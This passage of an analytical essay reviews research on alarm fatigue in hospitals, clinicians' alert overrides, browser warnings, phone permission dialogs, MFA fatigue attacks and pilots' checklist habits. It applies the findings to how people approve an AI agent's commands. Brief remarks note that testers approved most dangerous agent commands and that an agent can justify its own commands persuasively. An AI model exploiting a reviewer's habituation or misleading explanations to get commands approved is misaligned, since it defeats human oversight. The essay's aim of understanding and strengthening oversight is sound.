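| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, and only the slowest responses became much slower. The groups with the most preceding non-actionable alarms were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. Several alarms could sound during one long absence and end with the same visit, so the response times were not all independent.

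Bonafide and colleagues describe the result as consistent with alarm fatigue, but the nurse's workload or the child's condition could have caused both the alarms and the delays. A busy nurse takes longer to reach a room and has less time to reattach a loose sensor or ask a doctor to change an unsuitable alarm limit, so the needless alarms continue. A healthy, restless child sets off false alarms by moving, and the nurse may respond more slowly because she knows the child is in little danger. The researchers had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. They also acknowledge that the nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 admitted responding faster because of them.

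### What happened in a larger study

The Philadelphia group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, explain that they stayed on one medical unit to see whether the same nurses responded differently under different conditions. Two reviewers agreed 99.7% of the time about whether an alarm was actionable. So few alarms were actionable, however, that two people who almost always answered "no" would also have agreed nearly every time.

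This larger study did not confirm the earlier association. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), exposure to non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time in an analysis that included other factors. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response took 10.4 minutes. Several circumstances did make a difference:

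- nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 for others;
- nurses with only one patient took 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with several;
- responses took 5.5 minutes if the patient had previously had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 if not;
- responses took 6.3 minutes when no family was in the room, and 11.7 when family was present;
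- nurses with less than a year's experience took 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for the rest.

Workload could plausibly explain at least some of the earlier result, given the difference between nurses with one patient and those with several. But the larger study covered only a medical unit, so it does not rule out an effect in intensive care, where the earlier association was clearest. It also counted a look at the central monitoring station as a response, so the two studies' response times are not directly comparable.

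Most of these differences look like judgement. If nurses had stopped noticing alarms, they would have missed the ones for lethal rhythms too, unless those sounded different enough to escape habituation. Nurses may have come more slowly when relatives were present because they expected a parent to call for help if the child looked ill. They came faster to children whose earlier alarms had mattered, as would be expected if they had learned to distrust false alarms. Healio quotes the researchers' theory that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate whether an alarm signals a threat to life.

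Judging alarms this way is reasonable when fewer than one in 200 is actionable, but a nurse who stays away cannot see whether this alarm is the exception. The effect of experience is harder to interpret. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) attributes slow responses partly to long-term alarm fatigue, and also reports slower responses at the end of the working day. But experienced nurses may also respond more slowly because they are better at predicting which alarms can wait. If long exposure were the cause, nurses who worked more days should be more affected. A 2024 survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small and the nurses reported their own fatigue, so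 the survey could easily have missed an effect on behavior.

### What an overridden alert means

Clinicians override most prescribing alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that put the share between 49% and 96%. More recent figures vary as widely. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

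A high override rate, like a high approval rate for an AI agent's commands, does not by itself show habituation, because a careful clinician will also override an alert that is wrong. Some alerts are wrong because of how they were designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted physicians to verify a patient's home medications. It could appear before the pharmacists had finished their part of the process, when the physician could not yet complete the check.

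A physician who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason for overriding was that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and the second was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If the physicians did as they said, three in five overrides were informed decisions to use the drug with precautions. But giving a reason is only another acknowledgement, and it does not prove that anyone later checked the patient's blood or reduced the dose.

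Clinicians were more selective with an alert about nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, painkillers such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The override rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a drug before and only about 4% for everyone else. It was also lower for patients whose genes put them in the slowest group. These differences suggest that many clinicians considered the patient before deciding, although previous use does not prove that a drug is safe.

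The override rate for this alert was 40% in both 2020 and 2024 and did not change significantly from year to year. These figures are weak evidence against habituation in individual clinicians, because they combine everyone who saw the alert, including newcomers. Still, they show that an alert can be in use for five years without clinicians routinely overriding it. The rate varied by department, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, where more patients may already have been taking these drugs.

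Someone has to review the patient's record to tell whether an override was appropriate. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which experts did this for alerts about interactions with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is more direct evidence of harm to judgement than a high override rate, because the study separated inappropriate overrides from appropriate ones. It also suggests that the alerts shown alongside an alert may make it fail, even if its wording is accurate.

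### Workload and repetition as separate explanations

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that Ancker and colleagues say covers at least two mechanisms. These include cognitive overload, when clinicians have too much information to sort through in the time available, and desensitization, when they have become habituated to an alert.

The researchers tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and 1,266,325 clinical reminders, such as suggestions to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, a rate that could hardly fall further, so most of the useful evidence comes from reminders.

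Clinicians who saw more patients or handled more visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

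Part of the 30% drop could occur without any loss of attention. Suppose a clinician has time to act on one reminder per visit. Going from three reminders to four then lowers the acceptance rate from 33% to 25%, a relative fall of a quarter, even if the clinician reads all four and chooses the most important. This is still a kind of overload, but it is caused by too little time for the recommended work rather than by carelessness about the reminders.

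The measure of workload was also crude, because a count of visits over a year does not show how rushed a clinician was at any given moment. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their result does not conflict with the finding that nurses with several patients respond more slowly to monitors.

The researchers tested for desensitization using six newly introduced reminders. If novelty made reminders effective, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed this pattern, and many patients would already have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers concluded that the data did not support desensitization.

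But six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Experiments with computer notifications found that habituation can spread to a similar-looking security warning, so clinicians may have been habituated to each new reminder before they first saw it. Acceptance would then start low and have little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that so much exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

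When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, the chance that they would override later repeats for the same patient was 99.9%, compared with 58.4% when they accepted the first alert. Habit could explain why they almost always repeated an override, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can make overriding habitual and cause clinicians to miss a true one. But a physician who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to decide otherwise later unless the patient's condition has changed, so a repeated alert is useful only if it shows such a change.

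### Deaths in the official reports

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012 to the commission, which accredits many US hospitals. Eighty patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. Alarms went off for one man in intensive care with a head injury when his heart rate rose rapidly and his blood oxygen fell. Staff did not respond until about an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

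The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. Among the factors it does count, staff had inappropriately turned off alarms in 36 events, alarm systems were absent or inadequate in 30, alarms were not audible everywhere in 25, and alarm settings were improper in 21. An event could have more than one cause. Staff may have turned off some alarms because they were tired of them, but a nurse who misses an alarm because it is out of earshot is not habituated to it. The 98 events therefore do not show how many people died because staff had stopped taking alarms seriously.

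Most hospitals that reported these events did so voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that its database contains only a small proportion of them and cannot support conclusions about frequency or trends. The high share of deaths also does not reliably show how often a missed alarm is fatal, because hospitals have much less reason to report a delay that hurt nobody. The US Food and Drug Administration's database contained 566 reports of alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, which industry experts considered too low. Adding the two totals could count some deaths twice, because the periods overlap.

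Investigators have sometimes found signs that staff no longer noticed alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at a prominent hospital where monitors had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. Habituation would explain this well, but a nurse might also have heard an alarm, assumed it was false and forgotten it within minutes.

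### Fewer alarms and better responses

Hospitals can remove some alarms with little apparent risk. After Drew and colleagues' study, their hospital silenced alarms for a moderately paced abnormal heart rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment. None of the 4,361 alarms for this rhythm during the study month was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest. But they were only about 1% of all audible alarms, so nurses might barely notice their absence.

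A short delay before the monitor sounds could remove many more alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan neonatal unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented most of them from sounding, but it would also delay the alarm for every real emergency by 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues, who studied alarms for a dangerously fast heart rhythm in San Francisco, considered a 30-second delay too extreme because all 12 episodes that lasted that long were cardiac arrests. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for this rhythm. An earlier analysis they cite estimated that lengthening the delay for oxygen alarms from five seconds to 15 could cut their number by 70%, but it used past recordings and had no data on how the change would affect patients.

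Reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily change how people respond to the ones that remain. At a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues mention, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Pharmacists had accepted seven of every 100 original alerts. If the hospital had removed 50 of every 100, all of them alerts that pharmacists always overrode, the seven accepted alerts would have been 14% of the remaining 50, and the override rate would have been 86%. The rate could therefore have fallen this much without any pharmacist reading alerts more carefully. Measuring a change in attention would require comparing responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the removal.

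Nurses' own opinions are another uncertain measure. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* reports a pilot project that changed monitor settings and trained staff in an intensive care unit, and concludes that these changes were insufficient. Nearly all of the 24 nurses who completed surveys both before and after the project still said that needless alarms were frequent and reduced their trust. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and do not know how strongly it is linked to the number of alarms.

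There is some direct evidence that responses can improve. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses in intensive care began using a manual on managing alarms. A response counted as effective only if a nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating counted as ineffective. More than half of the alarms still received an ineffective response, and better responses do not by themselves show that patients were safer.

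Wearable monitors are extending alarms to patients outside intensive care. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerting in 30 of 48 studies, mainly positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient's decline. In other cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had been unable to keep up with them in the past.

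## Large-scale data on browser warnings, permission dialogs and sign-in prompts

When a browser suspects that a page is dangerous, it can show a full-page warning that the user must heed or click through. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted responses to more than 25 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June of that year. The warnings were for malware, phishing sites and faulty certificates. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

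| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates are historical. Malkin and Egelman (2018) wrote in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that recent design improvements had made people more likely to heed browser warnings, although many still seemed not to understand them.

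### Why people ignored some warnings more than others

Users ignored between 7% and 70% of warnings across the six groups, and they heeded most warnings in five of the groups. They were more likely to heed malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct, than certificate warnings, many of which were false alarms, as Herley had pointed out. Learned distrust of certificate warnings would produce this pattern. Habituation may have contributed too, because Chrome users saw nearly three times as many certificate warnings as malware warnings.

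Because the malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, these figures also show that users avoided between 77% and 93% of the dangerous pages they were warned about. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but their task was harder because they had to spot the danger themselves, while the browser had already identified it for its users. Browser warnings were also rare. Copies of Chrome that showed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three in about a month, while a developer working with an AI agent can receive that many permission prompts in a few minutes.

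Part of the gap between the two browsers on certificate warnings comes from how they treated repeat visits. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome asked again every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record one click-through, a rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten and record nine, a rate of 90%, although the person had made the same two decisions. The researchers did not measure how often people returned, so they could not tell how much of the 37-point gap this explained. They suspected that asking again each time also made Chrome users pay less attention.

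Chrome also blocked users from clicking through certificate warnings on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. The study left out warnings that users could not bypass, so if people are most careful on those sites, Chrome's click-through rate omits many of those careful decisions. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the gap. Differences in the warnings' wording and pictures probably explain some of the rest.

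The number of clicks seems to have mattered less. Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings more often than Firefox users did, and doing so took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. But Chrome users also dismissed malware and phishing warnings more often, even though these took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that once people have decided, another click is unlikely to change their minds. If so, asking "Are you sure?" after someone has approved an action will prevent few mistakes.

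### Quick answers and careful ones

Chrome users who clicked through certificate warnings often did so very quickly, in 47% of cases within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, with the same share leaving within 3.5 seconds. Speed also varied with the type of error:

| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half of click-throughs occurred |
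|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People therefore dismissed the most common error most often and fastest, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of warning fatigue. But the errors also differ in meaning. A site whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer produces the same error on every visit, so regular visitors expect it and can decide quickly. An expired certificate may surprise people who have used the site without trouble for months.

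Some Firefox users thought about what they were doing even as they overrode a warning. The final dialog had a box, ticked by default, that stored the exception permanently, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time. But Chrome users rarely looked for more information, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings.

Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Users of Chrome's nightly test version, intended for advanced users, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% in the standard version. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident that their computers are safe, or more curious about a blocked site. However, Linux users dismissed Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did. Overall, the results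 give little reason to assume that programmers will examine an AI agent's requests more carefully than other people would.

Users had looked more careless in earlier laboratory studies, where 55% to 80% clicked through the certificate warning in slightly older versions of Firefox. In one of these studies, 46% of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of another browser, 36% of people using their own bank passwords clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom had made-up passwords. A similar bias may have lowered the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

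The browser data come only from people who had agreed to share usage statistics, about 1% of users in Firefox's case. These people may also be readier to click through warnings, in which case the rates for the whole population would be lower. The Firefox figure for certificate warnings is also based on fewer than 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions.

### Dialogs that resemble a licence agreement

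People can also answer a dialog by habit the first time they see it, if it looks like one they have answered many times before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in 12 versions that differed in wording and presentation. Users were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button text made clear that the decision was voluntary, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite requests would increase consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it.

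People usually have to accept a software licence agreement or do without the program. Someone who has accepted dozens of them can learn to press the button as soon as the familiar layout appears. Böhme and Köpsell describe their participants as habituated, but a learned response to a visual cue is closer to habit. A polite or unfamiliar dialog lacks the usual cue, so the person has to stop and decide. The participants had chosen to use a privacy tool, so indifference to privacy probably doesn't explain why they accepted so readily.

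Careful reading could also explain part of the result. A button that presents the decision as voluntary makes it clear that refusing is allowed, whereas a dialog that looks like a licence agreement may suggest that it is not, so some people who accepted the latter may have read it and wrongly concluded that they had to accept. To distinguish quick responses from considered ones, Böhme and Köpsell examined how long people took and whether they opened the online help. They concluded that habit-like processing outweighed a small positive effect of politeness.

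An experiment in *The Fog of Warnings* measured how a security warning's resemblance to routine notices affects whether people click through it. Most of its 600 participants saw one warning during an online image-labelling task, either at the start or after dismissing 14 routine notices. When the warning closely resembled the notices, about 25% clicked through it at the start and about 46% after the 14 notices. For a slightly less similar warning, the rate rose from about 25% to 39%, but the evidence for this increase was weak. There was no detectable increase for two messages that looked quite different from the notices.

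The evidence against fatigue came from other participants, who saw a picture of a yellow duck in place of the warning and dismissed it no faster after 14 notices than at the start. But the researchers acknowledge that participants could have learned where and when to click. A similar-looking warning could trigger such a physical habit even in someone who was paying as much attention as before.

Extra clicks seem to matter more in cookie notices than in warnings that block a page. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024, preliminary draft) describes an experiment in which a browser extension randomly varied the design of cookie notices as people browsed. Participants accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. Among the manipulative designs, hiding some of the options behind an extra click had the largest effect.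 The difference may arise because people care much more about reaching a blocked page than about cookies. They would then click again to reach the page but choose the easiest option to dismiss a cookie notice. A permission prompt that makes approval easier than refusal could therefore have a large effect on users who have no strong opinion about the command.

### Permissions on phones

In 2012, the last page before installing an Android app listed the permissions the app requested, and users could either accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know the permissions existed, although they had passed the list each time they installed an app from Google's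 store.

The online survey also asked participants what three permissions, chosen at random from a set of 11, would let an app do. Only 3% answered all three questions correctly. The laboratory participants did somewhat better, with 24% showing competent though imperfect understanding. Even the researchers had trouble with one question. They had assumed the camera permission did not cover a user's stored photos, then discovered that any app could view or edit those photos without asking for permission. Someone who reads a request closely can still approve the wrong thing if the request poorly describes what the software can do.

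Felt and colleagues treat attention and comprehension as successive steps, so a failure at either makes the later ones useless. An attempt to reduce habituation with a permissions list that jiggled or changed color might attract the 83% of users who overlook permissions, but most of them would not understand the text. The researchers also saw some grounds for optimism, because one in five laboratory participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and the same share could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. These people could protect others by mentioning suspicious permissions in app reviews. A single alert reviewer can be enough if others learn about the refusal, but other people seldom see the approval prompts of a private AI agent.

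Android 6.0 introduced permission requests that appear while an app is running, often when the user tries a feature that needs the permission. Users can then judge whether a request fits what they are doing, such as a microphone request that appears after they press a record button. For *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked them about their decisions immediately after they made them. The participants accepted 84% of requests. They refused 23% of requests for the microphone but only 10% of those for the calendar. Whether they expected the app to need the permission was one of their main reasons for accepting or refusing. They said they were comfortable with 90% of the requests they had granted, so they may have granted the other 10% reluctantly.

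*A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) found a similar role for expectations in a larger sample, following 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days. David Lie, who led the research, said in the University of Toronto's *Privacy study sheds light on why we ‘grant’ or ‘deny’ app requests* that users were more than twice as likely to refuse an unexpected request. When the app explained why it needed access, the refusal rate fell by half.

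These differences are hard to explain as pure reflex, which would produce much the same answer to every request. But none of the figures shows how often people caught harmful requests, because the researchers did not know which requests were harmful. The effect of explanations is also ambiguous. An explanation can correct a mistaken suspicion, but the app's developer writes it, and a dishonest developer can write a convincing one. The same problem arises when an AI agent explains its own commands.

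The phone studies also cannot show how much of the apparent improvement came from asking at a better moment, because Felt and colleagues measured attention while the later studies measured decisions. Asking while an app is running, unlike asking at installation, also risks habituation. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) point out in *Android Permissions Remystified* that people who face frequent requests in harmless situations may approve everything afterwards. Android limited the number of requests by remembering the user's answer. This gives up renewed authorization in order to preserve attention, so a permission granted for one purpose can remain in force when the app uses it for another.

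### Sign-in requests from an attacker

People influence how many browser warnings and app requests they get through the sites they visit and the apps they install, but an attacker can control the number of some sign-in requests. Many organizations require employees to enter a password and then approve the sign-in on their phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger that approval request at any hour, as often as the system allows. Security specialists call this an MFA fatigue attack. MFA stands for multi-factor authentication, which requires two or more kinds of proof to sign in.

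An attacker used this method against the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. By Uber's account, the attacker had a contractor's password and tried repeatedly to sign in. The contractor at first did not approve the sign-in requests but eventually accepted one, and the attacker then reached several internal systems.

Someone in the contractor's position needs no technical knowledge to answer correctly, because anyone who is not signing in should refuse. But refusing does not stop the requests, whereas approving one does, so a person may give in despite noticing every prompt. Others may assume the system is faulty, or approve by habit while half asleep. The attacker needs only one approval. If a person had a 1% chance of approving any unwanted request, and each answer were independent, 100 requests would produce at least one approval 63% of the time. Sending one request to each of 500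 such employees would do so more than 99% of the time. Limiting the number of requests would therefore help even if nobody became more attentive.

Number matching requires the user to type a number from the sign-in screen into the phone app, instead of just tapping a button. When an attacker is signing in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the employee can't see it. With 100 possible numbers, an employee who typed one at random to stop the interruptions would have a 1 in 100 chance of being right. In the example above, this would cut the attacker's chance of success over 100 requests from 63% to about 1%.

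The number also ties the approval to a particular request. Suppose an employee signs in just as an attacker tries to enter the same account. The employee expects a request and could easily approve the attacker's by mistake, even after reading it. With number matching, the number on the employee's screen does not match the attacker's request, so entering it does not approve the attacker's sign-in. This protection does not require better attention or judgement, because the employee normally has only the number for their own sign-in.

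An attacker can still obtain the approval by deception, either by posing as technical support and reading the number to the employee over the phone, or by copying the number from the real sign-in page onto a fake one. The calculation above leaves out such attacks, so it does not predict how many break-ins number matching would prevent in practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has recommended number matching as an interim measure for organizations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant methods such as security keys. A security key checks the website's address, so the user does not have to notice that a page is fake.

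The US National Institute of Standards and Technology went further in its 2025 digital identity guidelines, which no longer accept a method in which people compare codes on two devices and press "approve" if they match, because people may press the button without comparing. Having to copy a number makes this kind of careless approval harder, since a person who has not looked at the sign-in screen has nothing to type. But the number does not show what the account holder will do after signing in. Similarly, a developer who copied a code from an AI agent's request would identify the command they were approving, but could do so without reading it.

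## Cockpit observations and accident reports on checklists

Number matching works because people must give an answer they can normally get only by looking. Airlines ask pilots for similar answers through a procedure called challenge and response. Before each stage of a flight, one pilot reads items from a card, and the other checks each item and answers aloud. For "Landing gear", the answer is "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels locked in position. The pilot who read the item then checks it too. The aircraft can take off whether or not anyone has read the checklist, so a paper checklist is not fail-closed. It protects the flight only if the pilots start it, finish it and look at what they are confirming.

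### Lists for doing and lists for checking

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, describes two ways of using a checklist. With a read-and-do list, one pilot reads "Flaps", and the other moves the lever and announces its new position. With a verification list, the pilots first set up the cockpit from memory, following a practised sequence across the panels, called a flow, and then use the list to confirm that the critical items are right. Most airlines preferred verification lists or a mixture of the two methods.

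Verification should be safer because it gives pilots a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose a pilot forgets a switch on one flight in 1,000, and the pilots miss one such mistake in 100 when they run the checklist. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft leaves with the switch in the wrong position on one flight in 100,000. A read-and-do list has no second check, so if an interruption makes the pilots skip an item, they may never return to it.

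But verification also makes it easy to answer from memory, because the pilot may have set the switch only a minute earlier. If he answers without looking, the second stage is no longer independent, because a pilot who wrongly believes he set the switch will also say that it is set. The failure rate in the example then rises back towards one flight in 1,000.

Dismukes and Berman (2010) add in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* that pilots can confuse a memory of this flight with one from an earlier flight, perhaps only a few hours before. Airlines' written procedures were often vague about whether pilots had to look again. For some items, such as whether the ground crew had signalled that their equipment was clear, pilots could answer only from memory.

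### Reciting the card

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, for about 140 hours. They did not tell the crews what they were looking for. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and studied accident and incident reports. Their study describes how crews misused checklists but gives few figures on how often they did so.

Some pilots recited the list. At night, a few took out the card but left the light off, so they could not read it. Others touched the card without taking it from its slot. One flight engineer kept his card wedged in a crack at the edge of his panel and worked from memory for a whole trip.

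Other pilots read the card but did not check the items. The pilot flying often gave the correct answer as soon as he heard the item, particularly during a busy approach, while his colleague kept looking at the card. Some crews ran several items together and answered them all at once. A few pilots seemed to know that their answers were unreliable, so they finished the exchange quickly and then looked over the panels to see whether the answers were true. This could catch a mistake, but only if they had time and were not distracted. Nearly all the pilots interviewed agreed that checklists often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song".

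Long checklists encouraged shortcuts. One airline's checklists for a short-haul jet had 81 items for engine start, taxi and takeoff, and pilots on short routes could repeat their checklists up to ten times a day. To save time, crews tended to set switches as they read a long list, instead of using it to verify switches they had already set. A short list could also cause problems. Two of the six crews whom Degani observed on the Boeing 757 skipped the in-flight checklists for an entire flight, and the first officers did not object. The researchers thought this airline's very short list had tempted crews to memorize it. However, both flights were also short, followed a long one and ended the crew's day, so these two cases cannot show how much the list's length mattered.

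Degani and Wiener recommended putting the most critical items first, because an interruption becomes more likely the longer a checklist takes. They also recommended repeating a few items that might change before takeoff, such as the flap setting after a change of runway. Otherwise, the items should follow the layout of the cockpit, so that pilots' eyes and hands move across the panels in a consistent order.

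A paper checklist does not show where the pilots stopped when they were interrupted. On a Republic Airlines flight in 1983, a control knob came off during takeoff, and the distracted captain called for the climb checklist out of sequence. The first officer started it, broke off to retract the flaps and answer the radio, then resumed. He later wrote that he might have left the center fuel tank's pumps off. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet, although that tank still held plenty of fuel. The crew switched on all the pumps, restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet and landed safely.

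Some pilots marked their place on the checklist with a thumb or a grease pencil. Several airlines required pilots to announce a "hold" when they stopped partway through, but most of those interviewed said they very rarely did. Degani and Wiener cite estimates that nuclear power plant workers miss 10 items in 1,000 on a list without a way to tick items off, and three in 1,000 on a list with one.

They also objected to answers such as "set" and "checked", and recommended that pilots state the actual position or value wherever possible. One pilot reported that his crew, tired and rushed late at night, had left the landing speed in the autopilot and the speed markers where they had been for the approach. When the checklist reached airspeed, the crew saw a familiar arrangement and the pilot replied "checked and set". They noticed the mistake only during the takeoff run. Reading out the numbers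 might have revealed it and, the pilot argued, would have taken no longer.

### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

For the 2010 study, Berman, an experienced airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights by three airlines and tried to record every departure from written procedure, however small. He saw the captain answer "closed" while looking down at his flight bag during these flights. He and Dismukes counted 899 deviations, with between one and 38 per flight and an average of 15. Of these, 194 involved checklists and 391 involved monitoring, which means keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot's actions. The remaining 314 involved tasks such as setting up systems, planning and talking to air traffic control.

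| Deviation in using a checklist | Times observed | Times caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Used a verification list as a read-and-do list | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without an effective look | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the checklist at a poor time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not start the checklist | 13 | 10 |

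The crews corrected most failures to start a checklist but few answers given without checking the item. If one pilot doesn't call for a checklist when expected, the other can notice. If a pilot answers without checking, nothing seems to be missing, so the other has to look at the item to discover a mistake. Crews often skipped that step too. Berman recorded 113 omissions of a required verification, and only one was corrected.

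Across all categories, 18% of deviations were corrected. An earlier study of airline flights found that 36% of errors were corrected, and a simulator study found 63%. Dismukes and Berman think their figure was lower partly because they recorded even trivial deviations. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, compared with 12.1% for first officers. The first officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or they may have been reluctant to challenge a captain.

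The most common monitoring deviation was a late or missing call of "1,000 feet to go" as the aircraft approached its assigned altitude. The monitoring pilot was supposed to read the altimeter and call before an automatic chime sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call about a third of the time. Pilots often called only after hearing the chime, so the call confirmed only what the equipment had already signalled. If someone had entered the wrong altitude, the chime might not sound when it should, and a pilot who was waiting for it would not call either.

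Most checklist responses, however, appeared to be sound. The checklists for one aircraft type at one airline required 117 spoken or silent responses per flight. If that number was typical, the 43 responses given without an effective look were about one in every 160. The true rate could have been higher, because Berman could not detect every case.

In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of pilots' deviations had no visible consequence except to weaken a safeguard, and 8.5% left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying too fast or with a system set incorrectly. A pilot could therefore go a long time answering checklist items without looking before discovering the bad habit. Crews with more checklist deviations before takeoff also tended to have more afterwards (correlation 0.54). This suggests that some crews were consistently less careful, although difficult conditions throughout a flight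 could also explain the pattern.

### How a pilot can look without seeing

Dismukes and Berman think some pilots looked directly at a checklist item and still got it wrong. On one flight, the captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. A pilot who has just set a switch, and has found it in the right position on thousands of earlier flights, strongly expects to find it there again. If he looks too briefly, he may think he sees the position he expects. Dismukes and Berman say the eyes must rest on an item for at least about 0.3 seconds to take in enough information.

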